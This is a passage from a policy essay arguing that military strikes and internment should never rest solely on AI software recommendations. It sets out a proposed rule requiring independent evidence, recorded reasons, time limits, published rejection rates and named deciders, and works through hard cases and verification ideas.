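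The argument about allies has become more pressing since she wrote. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser whether it is a good idea. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lead local people to stop helping an army. Summers wants allied governments to agree now which judgements should remain human, before they fully integrate the software. Allies also answer to different authorities, as the article on The Cove stresses. An Australian officer who receives a target from an American system would want to know what else supports it.

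The United States has previously published a limit stricter than the law. In 2013 the Obama administration announced that, outside active war zones, it would kill suspected terrorists only with "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. In 2016 the government published a count of the non-combatants it had killed in such strikes. But a president can drop a limit that an earlier president adopted as policy.

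Deeks gives only weak evidence that openness helped. She cites an observation that criticism of the Obama administration's record stayed limited for most of its first term. But by then the government had also ended harsh interrogations and closed the secret prisons, and those changes may have mattered more than any explanation.

Some of the benefits she lists would go to the military rather than to the people it flags. She expects courts to defer more to a government that has published clear procedures, and suggests openness may help "inoculate the government against future litigation". But lawsuits exposed many of the mistakes police made with facial recognition. If a public commitment made lawsuits rarer without providing another way to find errors, flagged people could be worse off.

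### Would the rule cost too much, or do too little?

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, acknowledge that any limit on weapons raises the worry that an army that breaks it will gain an advantage over one that complies. The worry is greater when only one side has committed to the limit. But many strikes allow time for a check, and internment nearly always does. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 new targets in a day would take 63 officers working eight-hour shifts. That is about three times the staff who ran Maven in the American exercises, but a small fraction of the 2,000 people who supported the 2003 cell. An army could therefore keep much of the software's speed by employing more reviewers.

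Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster way of fighting can't use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This argument is weaker when the enemy sets the pace, as when a mobile launcher fires and drives away within minutes. Even then, a camera view of the launcher may be all the further evidence an officer needs, since a launcher is much easier to recognise than a fighter without a uniform. Summers goes further and calls good oversight a source of strategic advantage. That is plausible for an army that depends on allies and local informants, but less so in a fight for survival against an equally strong enemy, where a few missed targets could decide a battle.

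Other critics think the rule would change too little. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, reject the idea that a person is in control if she presses "fire" when a computer tells her to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". The think-tank paper *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* (cep) warns that human oversight can formally meet a requirement while incentives and automation bias undermine it. An officer could satisfy Deeks's rule by typing "corroborated" beside every name. The critics are right that the rule alone would change too little, and an army can answer them only by making it more specific.

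Software may also improve until requiring further evidence causes more innocent deaths than it prevents, especially as human review can make good advice worse. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a comparison of several US Senate bills, describes one way to allow for this. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid the use of autonomous weapons for lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon's error rate was no higher than a human operator's. The Senate's annual defence bill included the ban without the waiver.

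An army could attach a similar test to its rule on recommendations. The test would have to measure total deaths as well as the error rate, because software that makes fewer mistakes per target can still lead to more civilian deaths if it finds many more targets. Nobody has published evidence that any targeting program would pass. The possibility of better software therefore justifies reviewing the rule every few years, but it is a poor reason not to have one now.

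Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an army was keeping its promise. Deeks concedes they may be unable to check, for instance, whether the military has avoided training its algorithms on biased data. She still thinks published standards would make officials more careful.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes a way to check that a person controlled each attack by a remotely operated weapon. The army would record what the operator saw and did, along with the names of the operator and the responsible commander. A computer would turn each record into a short code, called a hash, that reveals nothing about the record but would change if anyone altered it. An international body would collect the codes. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, the body could ask for a record, recalculate its code and compare the result with the code it had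 collected.

An army could use the same technique to seal a strike file at the moment of approval, so that nobody could add a witness statement afterwards. The seal would not prove that a witness was right. It also would not reveal a file that the army never sealed, though an inspector who knew of a strike could ask why that strike had no file. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for signs that a weapon is autonomous, such as reactions too fast for a human or more drones than people could control. A fast pace is weaker evidence of how an army uses a machine's advice, because the army may have checked its targets months earlier.

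### What "not solely" would have to mean

An army could write the rule like this: *nobody may order an attack on a person, or intern anyone, unless a named officer has recorded a reason that rests partly on evidence from outside the software and its data.* The table lists five requirements that would support this rule. The middle column gives existing proposals. The last column gives inferences from the results of civilian rules and review experiments. These inferences go beyond what the people and organisations in the table have asked for.

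| Requirement | Existing proposals | Inferred addition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | ICRC: never use a system's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and check it against all other reasonably available intelligence | The other evidence must not come from the data the software used |
| Recorded reason | Senator Mark Kelly's bill: keep records of targeting decisions. Marijan: document decisions so that independent reviewers can trace them | For every approval, the officer writes down what she relied on besides the software |
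| Enough time | ICRC: deliberately slow down at certain points. Human Rights Watch: keep speed and scale within what users can mentally cope with | A fixed limit, such as 16 names per officer in an eight-hour shift |
| Published rejection rates | None | Regular figures for how many recommendations each unit rejects |
| Named decider | Senator Adam Schiff's bill: an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. Altmann: record the operator and the commander | Also name whoever set the score threshold and the workload |

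Independent evidence matters most, because without it a careful officer with plenty of time can still approve a strike on a man who was wrongly flagged when his brother used his phone. The ICRC's version of the commitment covers targeting and detention. But unless the army also requires the evidence to come from different data, an officer could "cross-check" a flag against a report based on the same phone records.

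Limits on time and volume are easier to enforce but also easier to evade, since an officer can leave a file open for half an hour without reading it. A cap on the number of names at least removes the pressure to hurry. Just Security notes that the Senate bills do not settle how much time or information an operator needs, and that none of them addresses the pace and scale of attacks.

In New York, release rates revealed a policy that ICE denied having, so publishing rejection rates could be worthwhile even if it embarrassed armed forces. But a unit could raise its rejection rate by adding cases to its list that were sure to be rejected, so inspectors would also need to use test files and reviews after attacks. The ICRC recommends such reviews, and wants armies to be able to suspend a system until they have fixed any problems the reviews find.

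Naming the person who decides adds little if one commander's name covers a whole "class of engagements", because that class might include a thousand strikes. Naming an officer could also make her a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures she had little control over. The record should therefore also show who decided that she would review 60 names in a shift.

For the United States, the obvious place for such a rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but the directive largely does not cover software like Maven. According to Just Security, the House of Representatives' version of the 2026 defence bill would require an update that covers AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force. The updated directive would still not cover decisions on internment.

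### Hard cases

A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Altmann would exempt close-in defences such as Phalanx from a ban on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also doubt that one standard of human control can suit both defences against rockets and weapons that look for targets among civilians. The rule above needs no exemption for shooting down a missile, because that is not an attack on a person. But it would apply to firing on an aircraft with people aboard. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes before he fired on Iran Air Flight 655. That was perhaps long enough to ask the captain of the *Sides*, who did not think the plane was a threat.

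The rule is harder to follow when there is little time to act. Suppose software identifies a motorcyclist as a wanted man 90 seconds before he will disappear into a crowded market. If staff confirmed weeks ago that the wanted man commands a rocket unit, the officer has independent evidence about him, but none that he is the rider. She could ask a drone operator to describe the rider without telling the operator whom she expects. The rule should therefore apply separately to who the target is and whether this is him, or strong evidence against the wanted man could be used to justify a strike on someone else. If the software's match is her only evidence that the rider is the wanted man, she has to let him go, and he may later kill people. An army that adopts the rule has to accept that risk. The decision is easier if a gunman is already firing at her soldiers, because the shots are independent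 evidence and the software only helps to locate him.

Mass capture creates a different problem. Suppose an army takes a town and stops 5,000 people at checkpoints, and software flags 400 of them. Ten officers, each holding eight one-hour interviews a day, would need five days to see all 400. Meanwhile, the army would have to hold people because of a score, which is a real concession, though short of internment. It could limit the harm by fixing the number of days in advance and releasing anyone against whom it has found nothing else by then. The interviews would also preserve the direct contact with detainees that the ICRC considers essential.

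A rule that restricts only software could backfire, because a commander who is barred from relying on the software's flags might instead intern every man of fighting age in the town. The law of war already requires an individual reason for each internment, and an army should restate that requirement in its commitment, alongside the rule about machines.

When two programs flag the same person, an officer cannot tell from the flags alone whether the second adds any evidence. In the invented territory, suppose each program flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 8,100 fighters and only 99 civilians will get both flags, so two flags are excellent evidence that someone is a fighter. If the programs use the same phone records and make the same mistakes, 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians will get both flags, the same people one program would have flagged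 alone.

The ICRC warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process. For example, a language model that summarises intelligence reports might repeat a flag that another program had added to them. The rule should therefore not count a second program as separate support if it uses the first one's data or output. Two independent programs would satisfy someone who cares only about accuracy. But the officer still could not say what the man had done, so anyone who wants a human to understand the case should insist that some of the evidence come from a person.

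### Advice to spare or release

The rule restricts attacks and internment, but leaves open how much weight an officer may give a machine's recommendation against them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a low risk score to keep someone out of prison, but not a high one to send him there. An army could likewise let a machine's warning alone stop a strike, but never let a machine's flag alone justify one. If the army pauses by mistake, it may lose a target but could find him again, whereas it can't undo a mistaken strike. The law also supports this difference, because soldiers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a credible warning that a target is a schoolteacher creates doubt.

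The strike on the school in Minab shows why it matters whether a warning can stop an attack. Just Security, citing the latest reporting, says commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, though the Pentagon has not publicly completed its investigation. The commanders would have had to wait under a rule that any credible warning, from a person or from software, stops a planned strike until somebody has checked it.

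A warning should not protect a target permanently, however. Fighters who learned what triggers a warning could imitate civilians, for instance by carrying phones with harmless call histories. Pausing can also get people killed if rockets are about to launch. An officer should therefore be able to override a warning, provided she records the information she has that the software lacks.

Release needs more caution than a pause, because a man the software wrongly rates harmless may go on to kill someone. A low score should not outweigh a witness who saw him plant a bomb. But the detaining power has to justify holding him, so a drop in his score should lead to a prompt review. If the reviewers find no good reason to keep him, they should let him go, even if only the low score prompted the review.

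Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, note that diplomats have concentrated on AI's military uses and given far less attention to whether states may rely on it for humanitarian activities that the law of war regulates. The ICRC encourages armies to develop software specifically to protect civilians, with data on where they live and how they may react to military operations.

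Sparing one person can mean harming another. If an overcrowded camp has to release 200 of its 1,000 detainees and software ranks them by risk, each recommendation to release one detainee makes the others less likely to be released. To keep the commitment, officers would have to treat the ranking as advice to detain and read the files of the people ranked as the highest risk.
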